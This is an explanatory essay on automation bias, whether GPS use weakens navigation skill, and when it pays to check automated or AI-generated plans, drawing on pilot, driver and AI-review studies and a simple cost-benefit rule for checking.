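Expertise doesn't always make people quicker to give up on a machine. Kennedy and colleagues cite Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who reported that experienced pilots kept using malfunctioning automation more often than non-pilots did. Training and past experience may give pilots good reasons to expect a system to work, and they can keep expecting it to work after the first signs of failure.

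### Other tasks competing for attention

Psychologists divide mistakes caused by automation bias into errors of omission, such as missing a problem that the machine didn't signal, and errors of commission, such as following the machine's advice despite evidence against it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers took part, and half of them had the aid, which was very reliable but not perfect. The group with only the instruments did better and had a far higher response rate.

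This experiment is more informative than most accident reports because it included a group without the aid, which showed that the instruments contained enough information for students to notice the problems. In Philip Paxson's case, nobody can say whether an attentive driver without a navigation system would have seen the gap in time.

Professionals, like students, make such errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots of computerised aircraft through simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. A sense of responsibility may make people check, or careful people may be more likely to feel responsible.

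The pilots also tended to remember seeing evidence that had not been there but that they would have expected to see. A driver who says after an accident that the road looked fine may be making the same honest mistake, which is another reason to be cautious about the explanations in news reports.

Neither experiment shows the effect of competing tasks, which Parasuraman and Manzey cover in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They conclude that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects both novices and experts, and simple practice does not overcome it. This condition has the broadest support of the four, but the evidence comes from people who monitor equipment and may not apply exactly to drivers or planners.

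Following spoken directions can itself distract a driver. Dalton et al. studied people doing this in a driving simulator. The Independent's *Satnav 'affects' drivers' abilities* reports that following one simple instruction had no significant effect on their driving. With complicated instructions, they tended to drive faster, steered less steadily and were less likely to notice pedestrians who might step out. The directions weren't wrong, so the experiment didn't test whether people would catch a mistake. But drivers distracted in this way might well also miss a sign that contradicts the device.

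### A suggestion that arrives first

Drivers usually receive a route before they have thought of one. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested how such a suggestion affects experts. Thirty airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, were asked to reroute flights around storms. The experiment is probably the closest early equivalent of a person reviewing an AI agent's plan.

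Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning program, with ten pilots per version. In the drawing version, pilots sketched routes on a map and the program calculated fuel and arrival times. The on-request version could also find the shortest route within limits that the pilot set for turbulence and rain. The automatic version had both tools and also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

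All the pilots planned the same four flights in the same order. For the third, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the researchers chose weather for which the program automatically suggested a poor route. The program treated the forecast as certain, so it proposed going east, through a gap between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged, when a route to the west was better.

| Number of pilots out of ten | Drawing | On request | Automatic |
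|---|---|---|---|
| First flight: chose the program's route, which was reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| First flight: worked out more than one route in detail | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Third flight: worked out different kinds of route in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Third flight: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

On the first flight, the program's suggestion clearly changed what the pilots did, although two pilots who drew their own route without any suggestion arrived at the same one. Pilots who drew their own route had to build it one leg at a time. At one point they had to zoom in to choose the next leg, and they saw how close the shorter option came to the storm. Several then considered that the forecast might be wrong and stayed further north. Most pilots who got a complete route from the program looked at it on the national map and decided it was fine.

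The third flight is harder to explain as blind trust. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out an alternative in detail, more than in either other group. Several of them drew the western route, saw that it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then accepted the eastern route without examining the storms on either side of it as closely. One pilot said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

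These pilots checked the alternative more strictly than the program's suggestion. The program's route was already on the screen, so they fell back on it when they found a fault in the alternative. Requiring them to look at an alternative before approving a plan would not have helped.

Layton and colleagues emphasise that a design could lead 40% of the pilots to choose a poor plan. That was four of the ten pilots in the automatic group, but one of the ten in the drawing group chose the same route with no suggestion, so the difference is three pilots. If all five would have chosen it with either version, chance alone would put at least four of them in the automatic group about 15% of the time. The result from the first flight is much less likely to be due to chance (p < 0.004), though accepting the suggestion on that flight did no harm.

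It is also hard to separate the effect of when the suggestion appeared from the effect of getting one at all. Three pilots chose the poor route in the on-request version, where they could study the weather first, and four chose it when the suggestion appeared unasked. The order was fixed, so the pilots with the automatic version had already received two sound suggestions, which could partly explain why they accepted the third.

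Some pilots also chose worse routes when they planned alone. On the second flight, four of the ten who drew their own routes went south of the storm into headwinds, which took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. With the automatic version, all ten went north. On the third flight, one pilot drew a detour so wide that it used 24% more fuel than the better western route.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, combined results from the 30 pilots and from 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan flights from the ground. They concluded that an early recommendation can influence how people assess the situation as well as how they judge the alternatives. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested 32 professional pilots and found that continuous support during a decision could help them think beyond the limits of the system.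 The pilots' comments suggested that designers should help people gather information quickly and emphasize recommendations less.

"Over-reliance" is a poor description of much of this. Layton and colleagues call the label shallow because it doesn't explain why a pilot overlooked the storm. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the label can also lead to the wrong remedy, since organisations that blame over-reliance tend to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address all of its causes.

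*Weasel*, by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, found no sign that people copy fewer of a program's mistakes when they plan before seeing its suggestions, as they should if early suggestions are the problem. Eighteen members of the US armed forces worked on three scenarios with a program that lists an enemy's possible plans. In one scenario, the program's list left out every plan in which the enemy defended all the approaches. Five participants made the same omission, and four of them had written their own list before they saw the program's.

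Two of the three procedures in the experiment had people plan first. If Hayes and colleagues divided the participants evenly, 12 people planned first on that scenario and 6 saw the program's list first. The comparison would then be 4 out of 12 against 1 out of 6, and with so few people the difference is little evidence for or against planning first.

The flawed list did not lower the average quality of the participants' work either. Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete set of options may be less dangerous than a single risky route, since people can add what is missing. But only five of the 18 participants had at least six years of military experience, and three of those five repeated the program's mistake instead of adding what was missing.

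## Does using GPS weaken the ability to find one's way?

People in the experiments on wrong guidance had to judge an instruction using the knowledge they already had. Years of following GPS instructions might reduce that knowledge. Research on this is divided, partly because it addresses several different questions, though popular articles often treat the matter as settled.

Psychologists distinguish two ways of finding a destination without a device. A person can learn where landmarks lie relative to one another and so build a cognitive map, a mental picture of the layout, or they can memorise a series of turns, such as left at the church and then right at the next corner. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) calls these the spatial memory strategy and the stimulus-response strategy. The first depends on the hippocampus,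 a part of the brain that also handles memories of events, and the second depends on the caudate nucleus, which is also involved in habits such as riding a bicycle.

Memorised responses work well on a daily commute, but if the road past the church is closed, a list of turns doesn't help the driver find another route. A spoken instruction such as "turn right at the next intersection" has the same form as these responses, and a driver can obey it without noticing landmarks or keeping track of where the car is. Dahmani and Bohbot therefore suspected that regular GPS use exercises the habit system without building a cognitive map.

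People often confuse three claims about how GPS affects the ability to find one's way. The first is that people who follow GPS along a route learn less about that route. The second is that years of GPS use make people worse at finding their way in general, even without it. The third, and boldest, is that GPS use changes the brain. Evidence for one of these claims isn't necessarily evidence for the others. For example, a passenger who sleeps through a car journey learns little about the road, but that isn't evidence that the nap damaged their sense of direction.

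### What people remember of a guided route

The claim about a single route is the easiest to test, because researchers can choose who uses GPS. Dahmani and Bohbot describe an experiment by Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) in which three groups walked six routes. One group used GPS, another used maps, and the third walked unaided after an experimenter had led them along each route once. At the end of each route, people estimated the direction of the starting point and drew the route's shape. The GPS group did worse on both tasks than the group that the experimenter had led.

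*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviews 23 studies of GPS and navigation. In one of them, an experiment by Münzer and colleagues (2012), people with GPS made fewer mistakes on the way than people with a map or a compass, but they learned less about the layout.

Other experiments had mixed results. Six in the review compared what people learned with and without GPS. The GPS group knew less in two of them and more in two, and the other two found no difference. The two results in favour of GPS are weak, however. In one experiment, participants could use the GPS during the test. In the other, GPS users drew more paths than people who had asked passers-by for directions, but not more landmarks or junctions.

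Researchers also disagree about why people learn less. One explanation is divided attention, since looking at a screen takes time away from looking at the street. In an experiment by Gardony and colleagues, the device gave only the distance and direction of the target and left every turn to the participants, yet it impaired their memory of the place. Dahmani and Bohbot think people learn less mainly because they disengage from their surroundings when they have no decisions to make.

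Two recent experiments address this question but don't settle it. In *Navigating by Design*, Liu, Zhang and Sun (2025) had 75 students drive an 8 km route in a simulator with directions on the screen, spoken directions or both. Those who only heard the directions remembered the turns and the order of the scenes better, as the attention explanation would predict. But every student had some guidance, so the experiment can't show whether spoken directions are better or worse for memory than no directions.

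Savino, de Bellis and colleagues (2026, *Evaluating route preview as an alternative to turn-by-turn navigation in pedestrian mobility*) sent 195 students on a walk with either turn-by-turn instructions or just a route line on a phone map. The two groups were about equally good at drawing the route afterwards. If instructions impair learning mainly by removing decisions, the group with only the line should have learned more. But the line also removed the decision about which way to go, and walkers have more time to look around than drivers do.

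### Fifty drivers in Montreal

Dahmani and Bohbot studied whether GPS use affects people when the device is off. They tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. They interviewed participants to estimate each person's lifetime hours of GPS use, and used questionnaires to measure how often people relied on it and how dependent on it they felt. Participants then explored two virtual mazes without guidance.

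One maze had 12 paths leading out from a central platform, with mountains, pyramids and other landmarks in the background. Participants saw the paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair led to an object. The researchers then changed the pairs, so that path 3 appeared next to path 2 instead of path 4. A person who had learned where the path lay in relation to the pyramids would still find the object, but one who had learned "go left when I see the pyramids" would now choose wrongly.

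The other maze had eight paths. After learning it, participants drew a map and described the landmarks they had noticed and used.

People with more lifetime hours of GPS use noticed fewer landmarks (r = −0.26), drew poorer maps (r = −0.22) and used the spatial memory strategy less (r = −0.20). A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that goes with the other. Lifetime GPS use therefore accounts for about 5% of the differences in map drawing.

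Dahmani and Bohbot compared three measures of GPS habits with 11 measures of performance and found that 9 of the 33 correlations were significant. They tested only for the direction they had predicted, which makes significance easier to reach. In a two-sided test with 50 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.28 in either direction to be significant. Only one of the nine is that large, the correlation of −0.33 between feeling dependent on GPS and performance on the second trial with the new pairs. Most of the results point the same way, but each is weak.

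### What 13 people can establish

About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot invited all 50 participants back, and 13 returned. The researchers had not planned a follow-up at the start, and many of the students had moved away or could not be reached.

Participants who used GPS for more hours between the two tests declined more in map drawing (r = −0.52) and on the second trial with the new pairs (r = −0.68). Of the 22 correlations, 7 were significant, compared with about one expected by chance. But all 22 come from the same 13 people, and several measure related things, so a few unusual participants could produce several significant correlations.

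The published intervals probably also understate the uncertainty about each correlation. For map drawing, Dahmani and Bohbot give an interval of −0.79 to −0.21. They used bootstrapping, which draws 1,000 new samples from the people already in the study and can make the interval too narrow when there are only 13 people. The usual formula converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − k − 3), and converts back. Here n is 13 and k is 2, because the analysis held constant two measures from the first session, map drawing and lifetime GPS use. This gives an interval of −0.85 to 0.12, which includes the possibility of no link.

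A larger problem is that the cause could run the other way, since people who are bad at finding their way might use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue that such people would know this and rate their sense of direction as poor. Lifetime GPS hours had almost no correlation with participants' ratings (r = 0.07), so the researchers infer that GPS use came first and the weaker spatial memory followed.

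This argument works only if self-ratings reflect ability, and in this study they mostly didn't. The ratings did not correlate significantly with any measure from the eight-path maze. In the 12-path maze, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but made more mistakes when the pairs changed. If people can't tell how good they are at these tasks, their ratings can't rule out that the weaker navigators used GPS more. Someone might use GPS because finding the way takes effort, without thinking of themselves as bad at it.

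In the follow-up, the correlation between GPS hours and the change in people's ratings was 0.29, but the interval ran from −0.92 to 0.98, so almost any correlation, negative or positive, is possible. A third factor, such as a stressful job, could also have led someone both to rely on GPS and to do worse on the tests.

Dahmani and Bohbot warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few people, although they also call a causal relationship likely. The follow-up justifies a larger study, but it does not show that GPS use causes a decline.

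### Three averages

Miola and colleagues could combine numbers from 18 of their 23 studies. They calculated a separate average for each of three outcomes:

| Outcome | Average r with GPS use | 95% interval | How researchers usually measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental knowledge | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 | Pointing to places or drawing a map after learning an area |
| Sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 | People's ratings of themselves |
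| Wayfinding | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 | Reaching a destination, usually with GPS switched on |

The average for environmental knowledge combines experiments in which people used GPS on one route with surveys of people who use it a lot in daily life. It therefore doesn't show how much support there is for the claim about a single route and how much for the claim about general ability. The surveys all found a negative link between GPS use and environmental knowledge, but unlike the experiments, they can't separate cause from effect.

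The average for sense of direction is the largest, but it may reflect confidence more than skill. In Dahmani and Bohbot's study, people who felt dependent on GPS rated their sense of direction much lower (r = −0.58), but hours of GPS use were almost unrelated to those ratings. Stieger, Volsa and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Cognition in the Field*, followed 217 people in Canada and Australia for two weeks and used data from their phones to measure their time in Google Maps. That time did not correlate significantly with sense of direction either. People who doubt their sense of direction will naturally say they need GPS, whether or not GPS contributed to the doubt.

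The wayfinding result mostly reflects how well people find their way while using GPS, so it offers little reassurance about how they manage without it. Eight of the nine wayfinding experiments tested people while they were using GPS, and most of those found that it helped them arrive. The interval around the result is also wide enough to include both a moderate benefit and a moderate harm.

The ninth experiment, by Fajnerová and colleagues (2018), came closer to what is needed. For three months, participants spent about three hours a week wearing glasses that displayed GPS directions. The glasses had no effect on their wayfinding, which researchers tested before and after. But three months is short compared with ten years of driving, and Miola and colleagues rated the study as having a high risk of bias.

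They rated 69% of the studies as having a moderate or high risk. None of the 11 experiments reported keeping participants or researchers unaware of who was in which group, which would be hard with a GPS device. More seriously, only seven reported assigning people to groups at random, and ten gave no information on how reliable their tests were.

### Larger studies find less

If GPS weakens wayfinding in general, a large study should find that heavy GPS users navigate worse. Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, analysed 817 people in the United States who played Sea Hero Quest, a mobile game in which performance predicts how well people find their way in real cities. Players study a map, close it, and then steer a boat to a series of checkpoints from memory. The researchers measured how far each player travelled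 and corrected for the player's skill at handling the boat, based on an easy first level.

They also gave the players most of the questionnaire on GPS reliance that Dahmani and Bohbot had used. Reliance had no significant link with the distance players travelled (β = −0.03, interval −0.08 to 0.03, where a positive number would mean that heavier GPS users took longer routes). The test was sensitive enough to detect a link with another habit, because people who played video games for ten hours a week or more took shorter routes. The paper is inconsistent about whether the link with GPS reliance differed between men and women, so a small effect in one group remains possible.

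This is strong evidence against a large general decline, at least among young adults, but the game tests only part of the skill. Players get a map at the start and have to remember it. The mechanism that Dahmani and Bohbot propose would mainly affect the ability to build a map from what one sees along the way, and the game doesn't require that. Emre Yavuz similarly limited the finding to "wayfinding in new places with a map" in Dolan (2024), *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities*.

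In *How is GPS used?*, Topete, He and colleagues (2024) tested how well people build a mental map from experience. Their two preregistered studies had 249 participants, of whom 61 came to the laboratory. Those 61 followed set routes through a virtual campus and learned the positions of eight buildings. They then pointed from each building to the others and placed all eight on a blank map.

People who felt more dependent on GPS did worse (r = −0.34). The correlation with reported use of turn-by-turn directions was smaller and not significant (r = −0.23), and the correlations with use for route planning and traffic estimates were close to zero. With 61 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, if lack of practice were the cause, one would expect the amount of use to matter at least as much as feeling dependent.

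The 249 participants also reported how often they used GPS for places they had never visited, had visited a few times, or had visited many times. People with a good sense of direction and people with a poor one both used every function less as a place became more familiar. They most often used GPS to estimate travel time and traffic, which even a perfect cognitive map can't provide. Topete and colleagues conclude that people often use GPS to add to what they know. People may describe their own habits too favorably, but phone records in Stieger and colleagues' study also showed that people used Google Maps less on days they spent in familiar surroundings.

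People still find their own way in the places they know, which limits how much local knowledge they are likely to lose. New places are more of a concern, because people use GPS most where they would otherwise be learning a new layout.

### Lost skill and skill never acquired

Deskilling can mean losing a skill or never acquiring it. Researchers have to test the same people over time to show a loss, but to show that people never acquired the skill, they have to compare people who learned to get around with GPS and people who learned without it.

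Older drivers are useful for studying the loss of navigation skill, because most learned to find their way long before navigation systems existed. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues, 2025) studied 895 people aged 65 and over, who had been driving for 49 years on average. About 82% used GPS. More frequent users rated their own orientation as worse, but they did no worse on objective tests of orientation and memory.

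About 12% of the users in this study switched GPS on for whole journeys along familiar routes. If disuse erodes an old skill, the decline should show in this group first. Their average score on one orientation test was the best of the six groups compared, although the differences were not significant. They also drove the most, which may have kept them in practice, or they may have been fitter to begin with. The researchers tested people only once, so they can't rule out that some of this group had declined.

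GPS users drove about 6,900 miles a year, compared with 5,500 for people who didn't use it. Among people with poor wayfinding ability, those who used GPS also drove more. For an older person who would otherwise stop making unfamiliar trips, GPS may preserve more experience of the roads than it takes away.

There is less evidence on whether GPS stops people from learning to navigate in the first place. Yavuz, Manley and colleagues (2024), in *Individuals learning to drive solo before age 18 have superior spatial navigation*, found that people who had started driving alone before they were 18 navigated better than those who started later. Early practice may matter, although teenagers who drive early could differ in other ways, such as where they grew up. Topete and colleagues suggest that GPS may do more harm to people who start using it by the time they learn to drive. They did not test this,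 and it will become harder to test as fewer people grow up without a phone.

Neither kind of deskilling explains why visitors, who appear in many of the accident reports, don't know the local roads, since they had never learned them. GPS could have weakened their ability to find their way only more generally, by making them slower to work out the layout of a new place or less used to reading signs.

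### Does GPS change the brain?

Popular Science's *Navigating with GPS is making our brains lazy* describes a brain-imaging study by the neuroscientist Hugo Spiers and colleagues. Participants travelled through simulated streets, choosing each turn themselves half the time and following directions the other half. The hippocampus was more active when they chose. Dahmani and Bohbot add that its activity rose and fell with the difficulty of the navigation only when people made their own decisions.

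This supports the proposed mechanism, but shows only what the brain does during the task. Leg muscles also work less in a lift than on the stairs, but one ride doesn't weaken them. To show lasting change, researchers would have to scan people before and after a long period of GPS use and compare them with people who didn't use it.

Scientific American's *How GPS Weakens Memory* instead points to London taxi drivers, who have larger hippocampi than other people, and attributes this to their intensive mapping of the city. Even if that is right, it shows only that an unusual amount of practice can enlarge the hippocampus, not that using GPS shrinks it in ordinary drivers. Dahmani and Bohbot did not scan the 50 drivers' brains. They suggest, based on the drivers' performance in the mazes, that GPS users may rely less on the hippocampus, and they call for research on the long-term effects.

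### Would a better cognitive map expose a bad route?

None of these studies tested whether a weak cognitive map makes a bad route harder to notice, which is the important question for a driver's safety. The outcomes in Miola and colleagues' review include pointing, drawing maps, retracing routes and reaching destinations, but not catching a wrong instruction. The Seattle experiment on unreliable traffic reports came closer, but it compared a known city with an invented one, rather than drivers who knew the same city well with drivers who knew it badly.

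Whether knowing the area would protect a driver probably depends on what is wrong with the route. The woman in Belgium needed only a rough idea of where places lie to realize that she was not on her way to a nearby station. The same applies to other cases where the device had the wrong destination or put an address in the wrong spot. But these were a small minority of the accidents in Lin and colleagues' collection, and the most common fault there was a missing or wrong road attribute. A person can have an excellent cognitive map of a town and not know how high its bridges are. Philip Paxson might have known that the road over Snow Creek was the shortest way home and still not have known that the bridge was gone.

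Travellers need to know the conditions to recognise these dangers. Dahmani and Bohbot cite Aporta and Higgs (2005) on navigation among the Inuit in northern Canada, who traditionally find their way by wind, snowdrift patterns and the stars. A GPS device gives a direct line between two points, which is seldom the best route there because it does not reflect whether the ground is safe. Relying too heavily on the device can also be fatal if it breaks down.

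These field observations don't measure how many people lost the skill or came to harm, but they describe the danger more exactly than the maze experiments can. Someone who can read the snow has evidence that the device lacks. If younger travellers learn only to follow the GPS route, they lose a way to check it and a way to travel without it.

An experiment could separate these two kinds of knowledge. Researchers could randomly assign people to learn a virtual town by following turn-by-turn directions or by finding their own way, then give everyone the same directions with two errors. The first error would lead away from the destination, and the second would lead onto a road that had become impassable since they learned the town. If a cognitive map helps people check a route, those who had found their own way should catch the first error more often. They would have no such advantage with the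 second until they could see the damage to the road.

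## When it pays to check a plan

A driver who is able to catch a bad route still has to decide whether looking for one is worth the trouble. Nearly all routes are fine, and checking takes time. People who stop checking may therefore be making a sensible choice, and a simple rule helps to tell when they are. Checking pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the plan is harmful, d is the chance that a check would catch the problem in time, L is the loss if nobody catches it, and c is the cost of the check. This is the Hand formula from the Utah case with one addition, d, because a person can look at a plan and still not see what is wrong with it.

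The figures in the table are invented. L is $5 million, for a death, and d is one half. If the driver's time is worth $20 an hour, a one-minute check costs 33 cents.

| Trip | p | Benefit of a check | Time worth spending on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trip | 1 in 10 million | $0.25 | 45 seconds |
| Remote unpaved road after heavy rain | 1 in 10,000 | $250 | 12.5 hours |

Skipping the one-minute check is reasonable on the ordinary trip but would be a serious error on the remote road, since even an hour on the phone to somebody who knows the road would cost only $20. The device, the driver and the value of a life are the same in both rows, but p differs by a factor of 1,000. The driver's mistake is failing to notice that change. The British family in Australia could see that the road was unsealed, but they thought it was a shortcut.

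A careful driver can therefore skip the full check on most trips, as long as something easy to notice, such as the end of the tarmac, prompts a check when one is needed. The rule also doesn't account for the fact that people who check a good plan sometimes reject it. The Seattle drivers who discounted correct traffic reports lost money this way.

### How long a check should take

The rule treats a check as something a person either does or skips. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) instead works out how long someone should spend checking a draft written by AI. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. The reviewer is most likely to find the error in the first minutes, and should stop when the expected benefit of another minute is less than the value of that minute. The best checking time is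 κ ln(p/p₀), where p is the error rate and p₀ is the rate below which checking isn't worth starting.

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if the reviewer misses it. Catching it saves 590 minutes, so p₀ is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% of drafts contain an error, and less than a minute if 1% do.

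The model also shows how much time is lost when a reviewer misjudges p. When errors are fairly common (above 8.5% in this example), a reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is finishes about 12 minutes sooner, but the overall loss is 33 minutes per draft once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. A reviewer who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only 7 minutes. Someone unsure of p should therefore lean towards checking.

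Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked another model's drafts, each containing 9 figures, against company filings. When the reviewer's instructions understated the error rate tenfold, it checked 7 fewer figures per draft than when they gave the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none under the true rate. The experiment included no human reviewers.

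An AI agent's plan can have many steps, so the user also has to choose when to check. If each of 30 steps has a 2% chance of going wrong, there is a 45% chance of at least one mistake, and an early mistake may spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modelled the trade-off between time lost to interruptions and time lost to redoing work. They then had 48 people supervise agents with checks either at intervals chosen by their model or only at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. But their model includes only time and treats every step as if it could be redone, so a check before a payment or a deletion may be worth much more than the model estimates.

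### Why safe trips teach so little

Even a long run of safe trips gives only a loose upper bound on p, the fraction of trips that end badly. The chance of n safe trips in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. After 1,000 safe trips, the bound is still about 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the risk on the remote road in the table. A driver who took a road as dangerous as the remote one every time would have a 90% chance of completing 1,000 trips safely.

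A lifetime of driving isn't enough either. Two safe trips a day for 60 years, or about 44,000 trips, would lower the bound only to about 1 in 15,000. Showing that p is no higher than 1 in 10 million would take 30 million safe trips. A driver's confidence in an ordinary route therefore has to come mostly from other people's trips. On a busy road, the cars ahead are good evidence that the road is passable, but a driver alone at night, as at Snow Creek, doesn't have that evidence.

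The formula also assumes that all the trips carry the same risk. A thousand commutes on paved roads are very little evidence about the risk of a logging road in the snow. Lijo makes the same point about AI. Showing that its error rate is below 0.85% would take 352 checked drafts with no errors, and the result would hold only for that kind of task.

People may read too much into even a short record of safe trips. Aerossurance's *Complacency* describes a team of British track workers who walked back from a job near Doncaster in May 2015 while trains were running. Nothing happened, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch, and that walk ended in a near miss. After one safe trip, the upper bound on the risk is 95%, so they had learned almost nothing about the risk from the first walk.

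A safe arrival doesn't show that the plan was sound. A car may cross a weakened bridge the day before it falls. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) builds this problem into a simulation of 400 people who can solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. They learn how good the answer was only if they verify it. If they just accept it, they get a vaguer and more favourable impression.

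In one version of the simulation, the simulated people also became more likely to accept answers unchecked when they saw others do it. Overreliance, scored from 0 to 1 by how often they accepted bad answers and how bad those answers were, rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. Biswas chose the rules these simulated people follow, so the result shows how unchecked use could spread, but not whether it spreads this way among real users.

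### When checks catch less

The value of a check also depends on the person doing it. Suppose p is 1 in a million. A driver with a 50% chance of catching the problem gains $2.50 from a check, so a one-minute check is worthwhile. A driver who is distracted or doesn't know the area well may have at most a 5% chance of catching it. That driver gains at most 25 cents and would do better to skip the check.

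Someone who skips checks may get less practice and learn less about the roads, which would lower d and make the next check worth even less. The research on GPS and wayfinding doesn't establish such a decline. But even a check with a 5% chance of success is worth $25 on the remote road.

A low p can itself lower d. People tend to miss things they rarely encounter, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that annotators missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment, they missed more than half when targets made up 10% of the items. Dangerous routes are far rarer than that. A more reliable planner may therefore make checking less worthwhile, both by making fewer errors and by making each one harder to notice.

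Catching an error also helps only if the person can correct it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes this condition in a model close to the simple rule. The benefit of checking is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance of detecting the error, times the value of correcting it. That value depends on how well the person can do the task and how long it takes. If even the first bit of effort spent checking outweighs its benefit, the best choice is not to check at all. In this model, a small difference in checking ability can abruptly switch a person from one way of working to another.

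Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician was right on 44.7% of the cases without the AI and 39.5% with it, while the AI alone was right on 36.8%. From these figures they calculate that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors. That would be a very low d, but 39.5% and 36.8% differ by only one case, so the 9% is mainly an example of how to use the model.

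*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as agents take on longer and more complex tasks, automation gets cheaper while human checking gets more expensive. Companies then have a growing incentive to use the agents' output without checking it.

### Is complacency irrational?

To identify complacency, we first have to work out how much monitoring a machine warrants. Moray and Inagaki (2000), whom Aerossurance quotes, objected that to call people complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the fault may lie in the system's design. SKYbrary's *Complacency* reports the related argument that people are complacent only if they look less often than is optimal, and that the optimal rate is very hard to define.

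An accident doesn't prove that the driver checked too little, because even an ideal checker misses some errors. In Lijo's example, the best policy still lets an error through in 0.85% of drafts. Likewise, if a driver skips the check on an ordinary trip and gets the one bad route in 10 million, that bad luck doesn't make the decision unreasonable.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to calculate the optimal amount of monitoring for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently, which looks like complacency. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. The calculated optimum was also the same however reliable the automation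 was, although under the simple rule a more reliable machine needs less checking. Whether these operators are judged inefficient may therefore depend on which downsides the researchers counted.

There is better evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes and how much they gain from it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The researchers measured how often participants agreed with the AI when it was wrong.

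Explaining the AI's answer made no difference on easy mazes. On harder ones, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, people who got explanations accepted fewer wrong answers. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations were easier to check and when a correct answer paid more. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice, not an inevitable feature of human thinking.

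The studies show that people adjust their checking in the right direction, but not that they check as much as they should. The participants knew what a correct answer was worth and had the maze in front of them. A driver may weigh the trade-offs just as sensibly and still make a terrible choice because the risk is hidden. Moray and Inagaki's objection therefore seems right for ordinary trips and for dangerous trips that look ordinary. Calling a driver complacent is fairer when the driver had a clear sign that p had risen and time to act on it.

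### Unknown risks, other people's losses and habit

Drivers don't know p, and neither do researchers, since nobody has counted the trips. But to use the rule, a driver needs to know only whether p is above c/(d × L), which is about 1 in 7.5 million for the one-minute check. On the remote road, the check is worth making unless the estimate of p is at least 750 times too high. On the ordinary trip, a small error in p could reverse the answer, but the difference between 25 and 33 cents hardly matters.

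The objection is much stronger when a dangerous trip looks ordinary, as Philip Paxson's probably did. The rule can't help a driver in that position, who needs a barrier or a corrected map.

The person who decides whether to check a plan may also not be the one it harms. At Oxnard the driver escaped, but the train's engineer died. If p is 1 in a million and d is one half, a check is worth $2.50 to everyone combined. A driver who bears a tenth of the loss gains only 25 cents from the check, and would skip it if that gain were the only consideration. Huang and colleagues show that an employee who has less to lose than the employer may likewise rationally check too little, even with an accurate view of the AI's reliability.

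Professional rules can narrow this gap by making checking a duty. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) discusses the American Bar Association's Opinion 512, under which the right amount of verification depends on the AI tool and the task. Lawyers may verify less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results. This follows the same logic as the rule, except that the lawyer must also consider the client's losses.

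Checking is also partly a habit, and a habit formed on ordinary trips may carry over to a dangerous one. Interviews with AI users in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggest that both deliberate choice and habit play a part. Participants said they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time or confident in the AI. But some also described checking less without noticing it at the time. One said that finding a citation to an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". A made-up citation does little harm if someone finds it before publication, but a driver's first obvious sign of a GPS error may be an accident.

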